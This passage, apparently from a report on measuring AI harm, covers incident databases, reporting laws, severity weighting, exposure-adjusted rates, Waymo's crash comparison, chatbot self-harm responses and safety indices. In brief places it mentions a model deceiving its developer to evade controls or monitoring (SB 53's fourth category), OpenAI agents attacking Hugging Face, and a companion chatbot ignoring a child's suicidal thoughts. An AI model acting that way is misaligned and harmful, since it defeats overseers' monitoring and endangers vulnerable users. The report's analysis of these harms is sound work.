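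*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies a more elaborate method to news in several languages, including 674 million articles from one web archive. For each report, a program retrieves the 150 reports with the most similar text and the 150 with the most similar facts, such as the people involved, the AI system and the cause. A second model then estimates whether the original report and each retrieved report describe the same event. The final grouping is cautious, which avoids merging different events but probably leaves some duplicates.

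These choices greatly affect the totals. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. The monitor's six-month average of 326 a month amounts to about 3,900 a year, eleven times the AI Incident Database's figure. Stanford HAI points out that both series show a sharp increase, but both depend heavily on what journalists report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

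### Why the counts can mislead

The OECD describes its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* as a "media discourse monitor". On the monitor's page, it reports that incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The OECD conference talk *AI incidents analysis and trends* reported a rising number of incidents and a stable share.

Neither figure shows whether AI has become more harmful. The raw number of incidents can rise because people use AI more or report incidents more often, and a wave of articles about AI companies' stock prices would lower the share even if AI caused just as much harm.

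The subjects journalists cover also change over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the monitor's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. Some themes gained a larger share of the coverage, some shrank, and others came and went. A theme's share may fall because the harm has become rarer, or because it has become too ordinary to be news.

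*Language and country* matter for the same reason. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared English-language coverage in six countries and found that their news outlets emphasised different risks, as did left-leaning and right-leaning outlets in the United States. The AI Incident Database is biased towards English-language media, and Atherton and McGregor expect it to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events. If the database recruited an editor who reads Portuguese, Brazil's count would probably rise even if harms there had not. RiskNet corrects some of this imbalance, but mainly for Chinese.

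Duplicates inflate the OECD's figures, and detection errors can too, because incidents are a small share of AI news. The software examines about 1,000 AI events a day and keeps about 10. If it wrongly kept 1% of the unrelated events, it would add almost 10 false incidents a day and could nearly double the count. A small change in the software's accuracy can therefore look like a large change in harm. In November 2024 the OECD replaced its older machine-learning methods with language models, and it then began reclassifying earlier events with them. Counts from before and after that date can be soundly compared only for the periods it has reclassified.

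*Editorial rules* also change. The AI Incident Database calls its criteria adaptive, because experts have never agreed on exactly what AI is. Its October 2026 rules clarify that editors may record both a whole campaign and separate events within it. If a gang used cloned voices to defraud people in three countries, the fraud could be one record, or four if editors also recorded each country separately. Editors also add old cases as they learn of them, which changes the totals for past years.

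*Diffuse harms* may never enter the databases. Suppose hiring software lowers older applicants' chance of a job offer from 5% to 4%. If 100,000 older people apply, about 1,000 miss out on an offer because of it, but nobody can say which 1,000. The AI Incident Database normally excludes harm that its editors can't trace to identifiable events, and it files statistical studies of such harm as issues. RiskNet requires an identifiable actor, a type of event, an AI system, and a date or place. Of the 1,498 incidents in MIT's data in June 2026, only 24 were mainly about socioeconomic or environmental harm, while 567 involved malicious actors. Frauds are easier to record because they have a victim and a date, so this difference reflects ease of recording as well as how common each harm is.

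Diffuse harm can count as an incident if somebody collects enough cases. In 2023 an insurer faced allegations that it had used predictive algorithms to systematically deny care to elderly patients. Without those allegations, each refusal would have looked like an ordinary administrative decision.

Finally, *companies keep many harms private*. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported having an AI incident in 2025. If that percentage held for just 10,000 companies, 800 would have had at least one incident, more than twice the AI Incident Database's total for the year. The survey's trend also differs from the database's. The share of organisations reporting incidents was the same as in 2024, but among those that had any, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%.

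Companies also can't disclose harms they haven't noticed. Williams and Scurrell cite a survey in which fewer than half of organisations monitored their deployed AI systems for accuracy and misuse. Among small firms, the figure was 9%.

### What companies must report by law

Laws can reveal some of this hidden harm by making companies report incidents that no journalist knows about. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of *serious incidents*, which are events that lead to death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

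The duty applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They must normally report a serious incident to the national authorities within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

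Near misses fall outside the definition, because a serious incident must lead to harm. Many of the smaller harms in the databases fall outside it too. If a chatbot's bad medical advice gives someone a day of stomach pain, the company doesn't have to report it. A criminal who clones a voice to steal €500 from a pensioner probably hasn't caused serious harm to property in the Act's sense, even if thousands of other criminals do the same.

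California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a much higher threshold. It requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
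3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't apply to tests designed to provoke such deception.

Developers have 15 days to report, but must alert an authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

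Most of the harm in the news falls below this threshold. Williams and Scurrell describe a finance employee who transferred $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues, and a 14-year-old who died by suicide after becoming dependent on an AI companion that ignored the child's suicidal thoughts. Neither case clearly fits any of the law's four categories. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents injured nobody, so OpenAI would have to report a similar attack only if the agents had deceived the company in the way the law describes. The deception provision is still valuable because it can capture precursors, which are events that do little damage themselves but resemble steps towards a disaster.

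Williams and Scurrell say the published counts are severe underestimates because the legal thresholds for reporting are high and companies have commercial reasons to stay silent. Lower thresholds would give a fuller picture, but they could also overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. Whatever the threshold, the public will learn little about individual cases in California, because the state's yearly summaries, due from 2027, will contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

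### Weighting incidents by severity

A raw count gives an invented citation in a court filing the same weight as a death. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* proposes separate terms for serious incidents and disasters, and lists features that affect severity, such as the number of victims and whether the harm is reversible. But a death, a false arrest and a leaked medical record have no natural common unit. Even the AI Incident Database's curators often disagree about how severe an incident was.

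Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, try to avoid the problem by using a ranking instead of numerical values. They took 816 expert annotations, made in spring 2024, of the type of harm and the group harmed in AIAAIC incidents. They then ranked nine groups by how serious it is to harm them. Artists ranked lowest at 1, workers 5, users 6, vulnerable groups 7, governments 8 and the general public highest at 9.

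They define a score for each type of harm as the area under a curve, which simplifies to:

$$\text{AIH} = \frac{\bar{r} - 0.5}{M}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average rank of the victims and $M$ is the number of ranks. If half the cases harm users and half harm the general public, the average rank is 7.5 and the score is 0.78. In the real data, political and economic harm scored highest at 0.85, physical and psychological harm both scored 0.73, and financial and business harm scored lowest at 0.51.

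The score depends on who was harmed and ignores how severe the harm was. Political harm comes first largely because the ranking puts the general public and governments at the top. A misleading advertisement that slightly harms the general public adds more to the score than a worker's death.

Vei and colleagues call their ranking illustrative and invite users to choose another. When they randomly swapped up to five pairs of neighbouring groups, the order of the harms hardly changed. But under the most and least favourable rankings, the score for political harm ranges from 0.13 to 0.86, so people who disagree strongly about which victims matter most could reach opposite conclusions. The method also still relies partly on numerical assumptions, because averaging ranks treats every step up the ranking as equally large.

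*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* uses MIT's data, in which the ratings describe the harm itself. Each of the 1,498 incidents has ratings from 0 to 5 for ten types of harm, and each type has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the incident's description.

The method combines the three ratings. For each type of harm, the researchers count the incidents at each severity level from 1 to 5, then use extensions of the Gini index, a measure of income inequality, to measure how unevenly the incidents are spread across the levels. The table compares one of these concentration indices with the average-rank score for direct harm. A higher value on either is supposed to indicate a harm that needs attention.

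| Type of harm | Average-rank score | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Civil rights | 0.316 | 0.370 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 0.391 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 0.438 |
| Infrastructure | 0.251 | 0.459 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 0.461 |

The two measures rank the harms in opposite orders because incidents can be concentrated at either the bottom or the top of the scale. Environmental harm has the highest concentration index, almost exactly the 0.462 that would result if every incident had the same rating. Its average-rank score of 0.250 is what would result if every incident were rated 1. Its concentration is high because hardly any incident in the database did serious environmental damage.

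The paper warns that high concentration doesn't mean greater severity, but suggests that the highest-scoring types may deserve closer examination. These ratings give no reason to examine environmental harm more closely. The databases may well miss serious environmental harm because it is diffuse, but a concentration index can't reveal unrecorded harm.

Neither method shows whether total harm is rising. Both depend on the proportions of incidents in each rank or level, so if the number of incidents doubled and the proportions stayed the same, the scores wouldn't change.

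### A rising count with falling harm

To get a severity-weighted total, one can multiply the number of incidents at each level by a weight and add up the results. Larch, the invented assistant, had 400 cases of harm in its first year and 600 in its second. Suppose they break down as follows:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor cases | 300 | 530 | +77% |
| Moderate cases | 80 | 60 | −25% |
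| Severe cases | 20 | 10 | −50% |
| All cases | 400 | 600 | +50% |
| Total with weights of 1, 10 and 100 | 3,100 | 2,130 | −31% |
| Total with weights of 1, 2 and 3 | 520 | 680 | +31% |

If a severe case is a hundred times as bad as a minor one, Larch did much less harm in the second year, even though the count rose by half. If it is only three times as bad, Larch did more harm that year. Both sets of weights rank the severity levels in the same order, so ranking the levels isn't enough to tell whether total harm rose or fell.

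It helps to count the cases at or above each level. All cases rose by 200, moderate or severe cases fell by 30 (from 100 to 70), and severe cases fell by 10. With weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ for minor, moderate and severe cases, the change in total harm is:

$$\Delta H = 200\,w_1 - 30\,(w_2 - w_1) - 10\,(w_3 - w_2)$$

The three counts moved in different directions, so whether total harm fell depends on how heavily each severity level is weighted. For instance, if a moderate case is twice as bad as a minor one, total harm fell only if a severe case is more than 19 times as bad as a minor one. If all three counts had fallen, total harm would have fallen under any weights that rank severe cases above moderate ones and moderate cases above minor ones. Publishing all three counts lets readers apply their own weights.

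The number of severe cases is also likely to be the most reliable of the three. Journalists and courts already paid attention to deaths before AI became popular, whereas growing interest in AI can easily increase the number of minor cases reported by a lot.

### The case for publishing gross harm

Suppose Larch helps 1,000 people notice an illness early and gives 20 others advice that seriously injures them. The benefit may be a good reason to keep Larch running, but the 20 injured people received none of it. A report that Larch left a net 980 people better off would be accurate but omit the injuries.

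The philosopher John Rawls made a general version of this objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). When someone accepts a painful operation to gain years of life, the same person suffers the pain and lives the extra years. Rawls argued that adding up gains and losses across a whole society wrongly treats different people as if they were one person.

The objection is stronger if the harm falls mainly on people who are already badly off. In the AIAAIC annotations, physical harm affected vulnerable groups 22 times and ordinary users 14 times. Williams and Scurrell argue that companies test their systems with a typical adult in mind, and so miss dangers to children and the elderly. A net figure for the whole population could improve while a product became more dangerous for teenagers.

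Gross figures also have practical uses that don't depend on this moral argument. Victims may be entitled to compensation whether or not the product helped other people. Engineers can learn from one failure how to prevent the next, which is the AI Incident Database's stated purpose. For similar reasons, medical regulators record the side effects even of drugs that save many lives.

A gross figure is also harder to manipulate than a net one because it doesn't depend on a hypothetical baseline. A company could exaggerate such a baseline, as land developers can with habitat offsets. A company can still hide incidents or deny that AI caused them, but outsiders can investigate both.

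The main objection to counting gross harms is that it can make a useful technology look bad. A city that doubles its ambulance service will probably have more ambulance crashes, but the number of crashes alone is a poor guide to whether the expansion was a mistake. The city should consider the lives saved before cutting the service, and it should still publish the number of crashes.

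## From counts of harm to rates and net effects

Suppose people used an AI system 1 billion times last year and 3 billion times this year, while confirmed cases of harm rose from 200 to 300. The count grew by 50%, but the rate fell by half, from 200 cases per billion uses to 100. A hospital or compensation fund that has to help the victims needs the count, while someone deciding whether to use the system needs the rate, because it is closer to the risk they take with each use.

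Although the rate fell, 100 more people were harmed. Because use tripled, the rate would have had to fall by two-thirds to keep the total at 200. The total also matters more to people who never chose to use the system, such as pedestrians near a driverless car, because their risk depends on how much everyone else uses it.

In 2026 three groups of researchers tried to work out such trends from public data, and exposure gave all of them trouble.

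### Four trajectories

Mengesha and colleagues start with a narrow question because "harm from chatbots" covers too many different events to count. The question specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. For example, when Americans talk to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, in how many conversations a year does it encourage either one or fail to discourage it?

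The researchers then estimate harm and exposure for two periods. They use an official record if there is one, combine partial sources if there isn't, and turn to experts as a last resort. The two trends together give one of four labels:

| | Harm per use falls | Harm per use rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

The labels describe only the direction of change. The example with 200 and 300 cases counts as "mitigating" even though total harm grew. Mengesha and colleagues warn that a harm that is "concentrating" at a high level may be more urgent than one that is "escalating" from a low level.

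The self-harm estimate uses OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to the estimated American users of all chatbots gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The share of bad responses comes from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations, and was roughly 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. Conversations with bad responses therefore rose from 2.4 million to 4 million while the rate fell from 60% to 33%, a trend labeled "mitigating".

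The fall in the rate comes entirely from OpenAI's tests, because the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses in those tests. Dividing harm by exposure gives that same share. If other companies' chatbots improved less than ChatGPT, the true rate fell less than estimated. The researchers acknowledge that applying OpenAI's results to other chatbots became riskier as OpenAI's share of users dropped from around 80% to around 60%.

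Incident databases could not fill the gap. A search of the OECD's monitor found 77 matching records for 2025, but only three separate cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

They also estimated how uncertain the label is. They assumed that each harm figure could be wrong by a factor of 2 and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5, then drew many random values within those ranges. On these assumptions, there is about an 82% chance that the rate fell. The published weight for "mitigating" is only 59%, because the method is designed to lower the weight when some draws show the rate rising. "Unclassifiable" gets 32% and "escalating" 10%.

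Driverless cars are an easier case because American companies have to report crashes to the federal government. Reports of injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. The researchers estimated that driverless miles rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 crashes per million miles to 5.4. The 2025 mileage depends on the share of the industry's driving done by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company. The researchers had two estimates of that share, 49% and 68%, and averaged the results. The rate would still have fallen if they had used only one estimate, to either 4.4 or 7.5.

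A change in the reporting rules may explain part of that fall. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation, notes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that companies had to report even trivial scrapes until an amendment took effect in 2025. The 2025 figure may therefore leave out some kinds of incident that counted in 2024.

### Correcting for delay and attention

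Epidemiologists have long worked with counts that arrive late and depend on how many people get tested. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies epidemiological methods to AI. Its model combines records from the AI Incident Database with a proxy for exposure, a correction for late reports, and Google search data as a measure of public attention. It then assigns each month to one of six phases, ranging from no known incidents, through rapid expansion, to rare and mitigated.

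The delay correction matters most for recent months, because many of their incidents have not yet reached the news. In its simplest form it is:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n}{F(t)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of incidents known so far, and $F(t)$ is the share that usually becomes known within $t$ days. For driverless cars, the researchers' fitted curve implies that about 59% become known within 30 days. If six incidents are known at that point, the estimated total is about ten. The correction assumes that delays stay the same, and it can't account for incidents that nobody ever reports.

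The attention correction removes the part of the count that rises and falls with Google searches. This should filter out media excitement, but a real increase in harm also makes people search, so the correction can remove some of that increase.

California offers a rare chance to test such a model. Companies that test driverless cars there must report every collision within ten days, whether or not journalists notice. Abraham and colleagues assigned phases to each month twice, once from the AI Incident Database and once from the official collision reports. The two agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was:

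$$\kappa = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} = 0.062$$

The database had no incidents in more than half the months compared, although companies reported at least one collision every month. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The media-based measure of risk went up because coverage surged, while Cruise's collisions fell almost to zero.

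Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, have no official record to check against. To measure exposure, the researchers counted the "stars" that programmers gave eight popular deepfake tools on the software site GitHub, giving older stars less weight. After the corrections, risk jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months.

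That result held when the researchers varied the model's settings, but stars measure only programmers' interest, so someone who makes a deepfake on a commercial website adds nothing to the exposure figure. If use grew much faster than stars did, the jump may reflect more deepfakes rather than more harm from each one. The researchers also relied partly on judgement to classify the phase. Under the model's full rules, the period was "endemic mitigated", but the researchers called it "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any outside measure had reduced the risk at a structural level.

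Abraham and colleagues conclude that the model can't determine phases alone and recommend that expert panels do so, using the model as one input. As a demonstration, they read the incident reports and identified Waymo's arrival in California, Cruise's expansion and Cruise's withdrawal. They acknowledge that these were changes in the number of cars on the road. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence that experts could detect a change in danger per mile.

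### Incidents and usage since 2023

The broadest comparison comes from insurers, who need to know whether premiums should rise in line with their customers' use of AI. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) built one index of incidents and another of usage. For each index, they set every data series to 1 in 2023, or in its first year with data, and then averaged the series.

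| Index | What it combines | Value in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database; lawsuits; OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures on removed content, banned accounts and reports to a child-protection centre | 3.77 |
| Usage | Users of ChatGPT and Gemini; ChatGPT messages; text processed by AI models; business spending on AI models, counted twice | 19.26 |

Incidents per unit of usage fell to 3.77 / 19.26, or about 20% of the 2023 level. The researchers then recalculated the ratio without each series in turn and without each pair, and it fell in 44 of the 45 versions. The exception left out both the database and the lawsuits, so only the companies' own figures remained, and these were incomplete for 2023.

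This test shows that no single series is responsible for the result, but it does little to rule out a bias that several series share. Trout and colleagues suspect that journalists and the public report a shrinking proportion of AI failures as the technology becomes routine. If that proportion halved, the true rate fell by 61% instead of 80%. The proportion would have had to drop to a fifth of its initial level to account for the whole decline, which seems unlikely in two years.

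The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller change. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by about 12%. OpenAI may have become better at finding violations, in which case the true rate fell further.

The indices also combine very different things. A banned account may mean that the company prevented a harm, whereas a lawsuit alleges that one occurred. Reasoning models can process far more text per answer, which raises the usage index without giving people more chances to be harmed. With only three years of data, Trout and colleagues describe their conclusion as directional, not definitive.

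Trout and colleagues also think that the worst incidents are causing larger losses. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, while by 2025 families were suing AI companies over deaths. If incidents per use fall to a fifth but the average loss per incident rises more than fivefold, the average loss per use rises. Trout and colleagues give examples of larger losses but don't track the average loss per incident over time, so their ratio can't show whether the loss per use has fallen.

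### Net harm and the Waymo comparison

All three studies measure gross harm. Calculating net harm requires a second rate:

$$\text{net harm} = E\,(r_{\text{AI}} - r_0)$$

Here $E$ is exposure, $r_{\text{AI}}$ is the rate of harm with AI, and $r_0$ is the rate of harm from whatever people would have done instead. Nobody can observe $r_0$ directly, so researchers need a good substitute for it.

Driverless cars have one of the best substitutes, because people still drive on the same streets. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Gross harm was therefore about 182 injury crashes. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1,023 over the same distance, so net harm was about −841 crashes, a reduction of 82% from the expected number.

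The gross figures include crashes that the company did little to cause. The news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit him. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 of the company's more serious crashes and found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them.

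Waymo's comparison is possible because a crash is a definite event, the company publishes its mileage, and police have recorded human crashes for decades. The human benchmark still requires adjustment. Waymo uses police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%.

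IIHS checked the claim independently, using federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. The crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and the injury crash rate was 81% lower. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

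Results for individual cities are less settled. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, a larger reduction than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, the smallest reduction of the three cities. The two analyses cover different years and types of crash, and Waymo gives extra weight to busy areas, which may also raise the human crash rate it uses as a benchmark.

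Waymo's comparison leaves out some harm. In October 2025 a Waymo entered a freeway by mistake and stopped in a lane. An SUV tried to go around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people complained of back pain. The comparison covers neither freeways nor crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo. The contact rule is fair, because police records also leave out vehicles that nobody touched. But it excludes crashes that a Waymo can cause by stopping in the wrong place, and Understanding AI found that when Waymos made mistakes, they were usually too cautious.

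The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used as the benchmark. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Waymo cites an insurance study that found a 90% reduction in injury claims compared with newer cars, which tend to be safer, and a 92% reduction compared with all cars. Waymo also acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

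The estimate of 841 prevented injury crashes assumes that a person would otherwise have driven every one of Waymo's miles. Some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home, and robotaxis drive empty between trips. If only half of the miles replaced human driving, the number of crashes expected from human drivers falls to about 511 and the net reduction to about 330, ignoring any injuries on the bus. The reduction disappears only if fewer than 18% of the miles replaced human driving. We can therefore be much more confident that Waymo has reduced injuries than that the exact figure is right.

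### Chatbots and mental health

A similar estimate for chatbots would require a count of injuries, which the 4 million bad conversations do not provide. Most of those conversations probably led to no physical harm, while a few may have contributed to a death. The estimate of exposure is also uncertain because it depends on OpenAI's figures. As of May 2026, Google had not published the share of Gemini users who have such conversations.

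The hardest term to estimate is $r_0$. Without a chatbot, a person in distress might have called a friend, seen a therapist, searched the web or told nobody. Comparing chatbot users with everyone else would be misleading, because people who discuss suicide with a chatbot were probably already at higher risk.

Suppose that, of the 12 million conversations in 2025, one in every 20,000 contributed to a suicide attempt and one in every 10,000 prevented one. Chatbots would then have contributed to 600 attempts and prevented 1,200, for a net harm of −600. If the two rates were swapped, net harm would be +600. These rates are invented, but existing records could not rule out either case. A death can lead to a lawsuit and a news story, but a person who decides to live after a conversation rarely appears in any database.

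Researchers with access to medical records could check whether self-harm among ChatGPT users fell after OpenAI's improvements in August 2025. This would compare a safer chatbot with a less safe one, but it would not show whether either is better than no chatbot. A trial that offered a chatbot to people chosen at random could show that, but it would need very many participants because suicide attempts are rare.

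### AI-aided cybercrime

Even the gross harm from cybercrime is difficult to establish. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify AI-aided attacks on large financial companies using yearly reports from the telecoms company Verizon. Recorded data breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300, but those at companies known to be large fell from 117 to 50. The researchers think the fall mostly reflects changes in who supplied Verizon with data. They also had no figure for attempted attacks, because criminals don't report their failures. They therefore labelled the trend "unclassifiable".

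The sources don't record which breaches involved AI either. The researchers assumed that nearly every sophisticated attack on the sector now involves AI, even if only to help write an email. That assumption is reasonable for a gross count, but it leaves no current group of attacks without AI for comparison. Earlier years are a poor substitute because companies' defences and criminals' other methods have also changed.

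Estimates of losses from AI-related fraud depend heavily on the definition used. The FBI reported that in 2025, investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI involved losses of $632 million. Cryptocurrency investment fraud, a wider category that the FBI associates with AI-generated media, accounted for $7.28 billion, more than eleven times as much. Neither figure measures net harm, because criminals ran such frauds before they had AI tools. Nobody has measured what share of the larger sum would not have been lost without AI, but a tenth would mean $728 million in additional losses and half would mean $3.64 billion.

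A full estimate would also have to subtract the crimes that AI prevents. Anthropic initially restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown software flaws by itself, so that defenders could repair their systems first. Each repair may have stopped several attacks or none, and a company that AI protected looks the same in breach statistics as one that nobody attacked.

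## Combining safety tests and grades into one score

Records of harm become available late, and hardly any exist for AI-aided crime. Several organisations therefore assess AI models and their developers directly, then combine the results into an aggregate index that ranks them by safety.

### How to average two tests

Anyone who builds such an index has to choose what to include, how to put the results on a common scale, how to weight them, and how to average them. Each choice can change the ranking. Suppose two models take two safety tests, each marked out of 100. Model A scores 95 and 25, and model B scores 58 on both.

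The usual average, the arithmetic mean, puts model A ahead by 60 to 58. The *geometric mean* multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, which lowers the result when the scores are uneven:

$$\sqrt{95 \times 25} \approx 49 \qquad \sqrt{58 \times 58} = 58$$

Model B now leads by 58 to 49. It also leads under several other reasonable methods:

| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 58 |
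| Arithmetic mean with 45% of the weight on the first test | 56.5 | 58 |
| Arithmetic mean after stretching the second test's scale | 53.8 | 76.5 |
| Geometric mean | 48.7 | 58 |
| Lower of the two scores | 25 | 58 |

If scores on the second test range only from 20 to 60 across all models, the index's makers stretch the scale so that 20 becomes 0 and 60 becomes 100. Model A's 25 then becomes 12.5, and model B's 58 becomes 95.

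The best way to average test scores depends on how the harm happens. Suppose each of two tests covers one kind of dangerous request, and the score is the percentage that the model refuses. Out of 100 requests of each kind, model A fulfils 75 of one and 5 of the other, while model B fulfils 42 of each. If people send both kinds equally often and both do equal damage, the arithmetic mean is appropriate, and model A is slightly safer because it fulfils 80 requests in total, compared with 84 for model B. But a criminal who can reach the same goal with either kind will use the one that works more often, so each model's lower score is the better guide, and model B is safer. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* applies similar reasoning to the whole industry, because criminals can also choose the least protected model.

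Scales can also be relative. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* describes a test that grades chatbots against a reference set of models available at the time. A good grade means that a chatbot seems no riskier than those models on the hazards tested. If every model became safer at the same pace and MLCommons kept updating the reference set, the grades would never improve.

### Grading companies

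The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators range from scores on safety benchmarks to whether employees can safely report concerns.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute gather evidence from company documents, the news and a survey of the companies, then sort it by indicator. One of the resulting sheets, *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), covers outside tests before a model's release. The entry for Z.ai, a Chinese developer, names the tester, an academy under a government ministry. Z.ai said in the survey that the most access it has given outsiders was unlimited queries to a version of a model without safety training or filters.

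Seven experts read the sheets and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know about. Each expert decides which evidence matters most, because the institute sets no fixed weights and the experts don't score individual indicators. The institute converts the letters into numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, with a plus or minus worth about 0.3. It averages the experts' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores.

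The final average weights all six domains equally, whether a domain has four indicators or ten. *Existential safety*, which covers companies' plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, therefore counts as much as *information sharing*. The ten information-sharing indicators include whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Someone who opposes such a ban has a reason to leave that second indicator out.

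Because the index uses an arithmetic mean, companies can make up for a bad grade in one domain with a good grade in another. In the summer edition, six of the nine companies got an F for existential safety and none did better than a D+. If each company's total were its lowest domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie at D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and everyone else would fail.

Anthropic's first place depends less on these choices, because it leads in five of the six domains. OpenAI could overtake it only if the remaining domain, risk assessment, had a very large weight. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are only 0.01 points apart, so almost any change in the weights could reverse their order.

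### What an unchanged score means

The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December 2025. Between the two editions the scores of the two leading companies barely moved, although most of their domain grades did:

| Domain | Anthropic, winter 2025 | Anthropic, summer 2026 | OpenAI, winter 2025 | OpenAI, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B | C+ | B | C+ |
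| Current harms | C+ | B− | C− | C |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | B− | C+ | C+ |
| Existential safety | D | D+ | D | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | B− | B | C+ | C |
| Information sharing | A− | B+ | B | B− |
| Overall score | 2.67 | 2.66 | 2.31 | 2.28 |

Four of Anthropic's six grades rose and two fell, so its total barely changed. OpenAI's total fell by only 0.03, but this took it below 2.3, the boundary for a C+. OpenAI's grade is a C in the summer scorecard but still a C+ in the text of the same report.

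Opposite changes can also offset each other within a domain. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B−, and the experts judged the framework the most detailed in the industry. But Anthropic had also weakened its most important commitment, a promise to pause development if its models became too dangerous, and one expert thought this retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". A reader who saw only the grades would not know about this change.

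The institute also changed the index between the editions by adding two indicators to the current-harms domain, one for companies' responses to major safety incidents and one for military use of their models. Incidents had already affected the grades before they had their own indicator. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that current-harms scores had fallen considerably in the winter edition, partly because of incidents involving ChatGPT. The new incident indicator may therefore have changed the grades less than expected, but nobody outside the panel can tell by how much.

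The panel went from eight experts to seven, of whom six had served before. Suppose five experts grade a domain, and one is replaced by a newcomer who marks a full grade higher. The domain's score rises by 0.2 and the company's total by 0.03, which is as large as OpenAI's entire change. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, but it could publish the average of the six experts who served both times, which would show how much of each change came from the change in membership.

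An industry average depends on which companies are included. The average score fell from 1.56 for eight companies to 1.27 for nine, partly because Mistral, a French company, joined the index in the summer and came last with 0.33. Without Mistral the average is 1.39, so the average for the original eight companies also fell.

How much a company discloses also affects its score. xAI stopped answering the survey and fell from 1.17 to 0.65, while Meta answered for the first time in several editions and rose from 1.10 to 1.32. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that says little about its practices. Silence probably doesn't fully explain xAI's fall, because the experts also criticised the company over its chatbot Grok, which people used to make sexual images of children.

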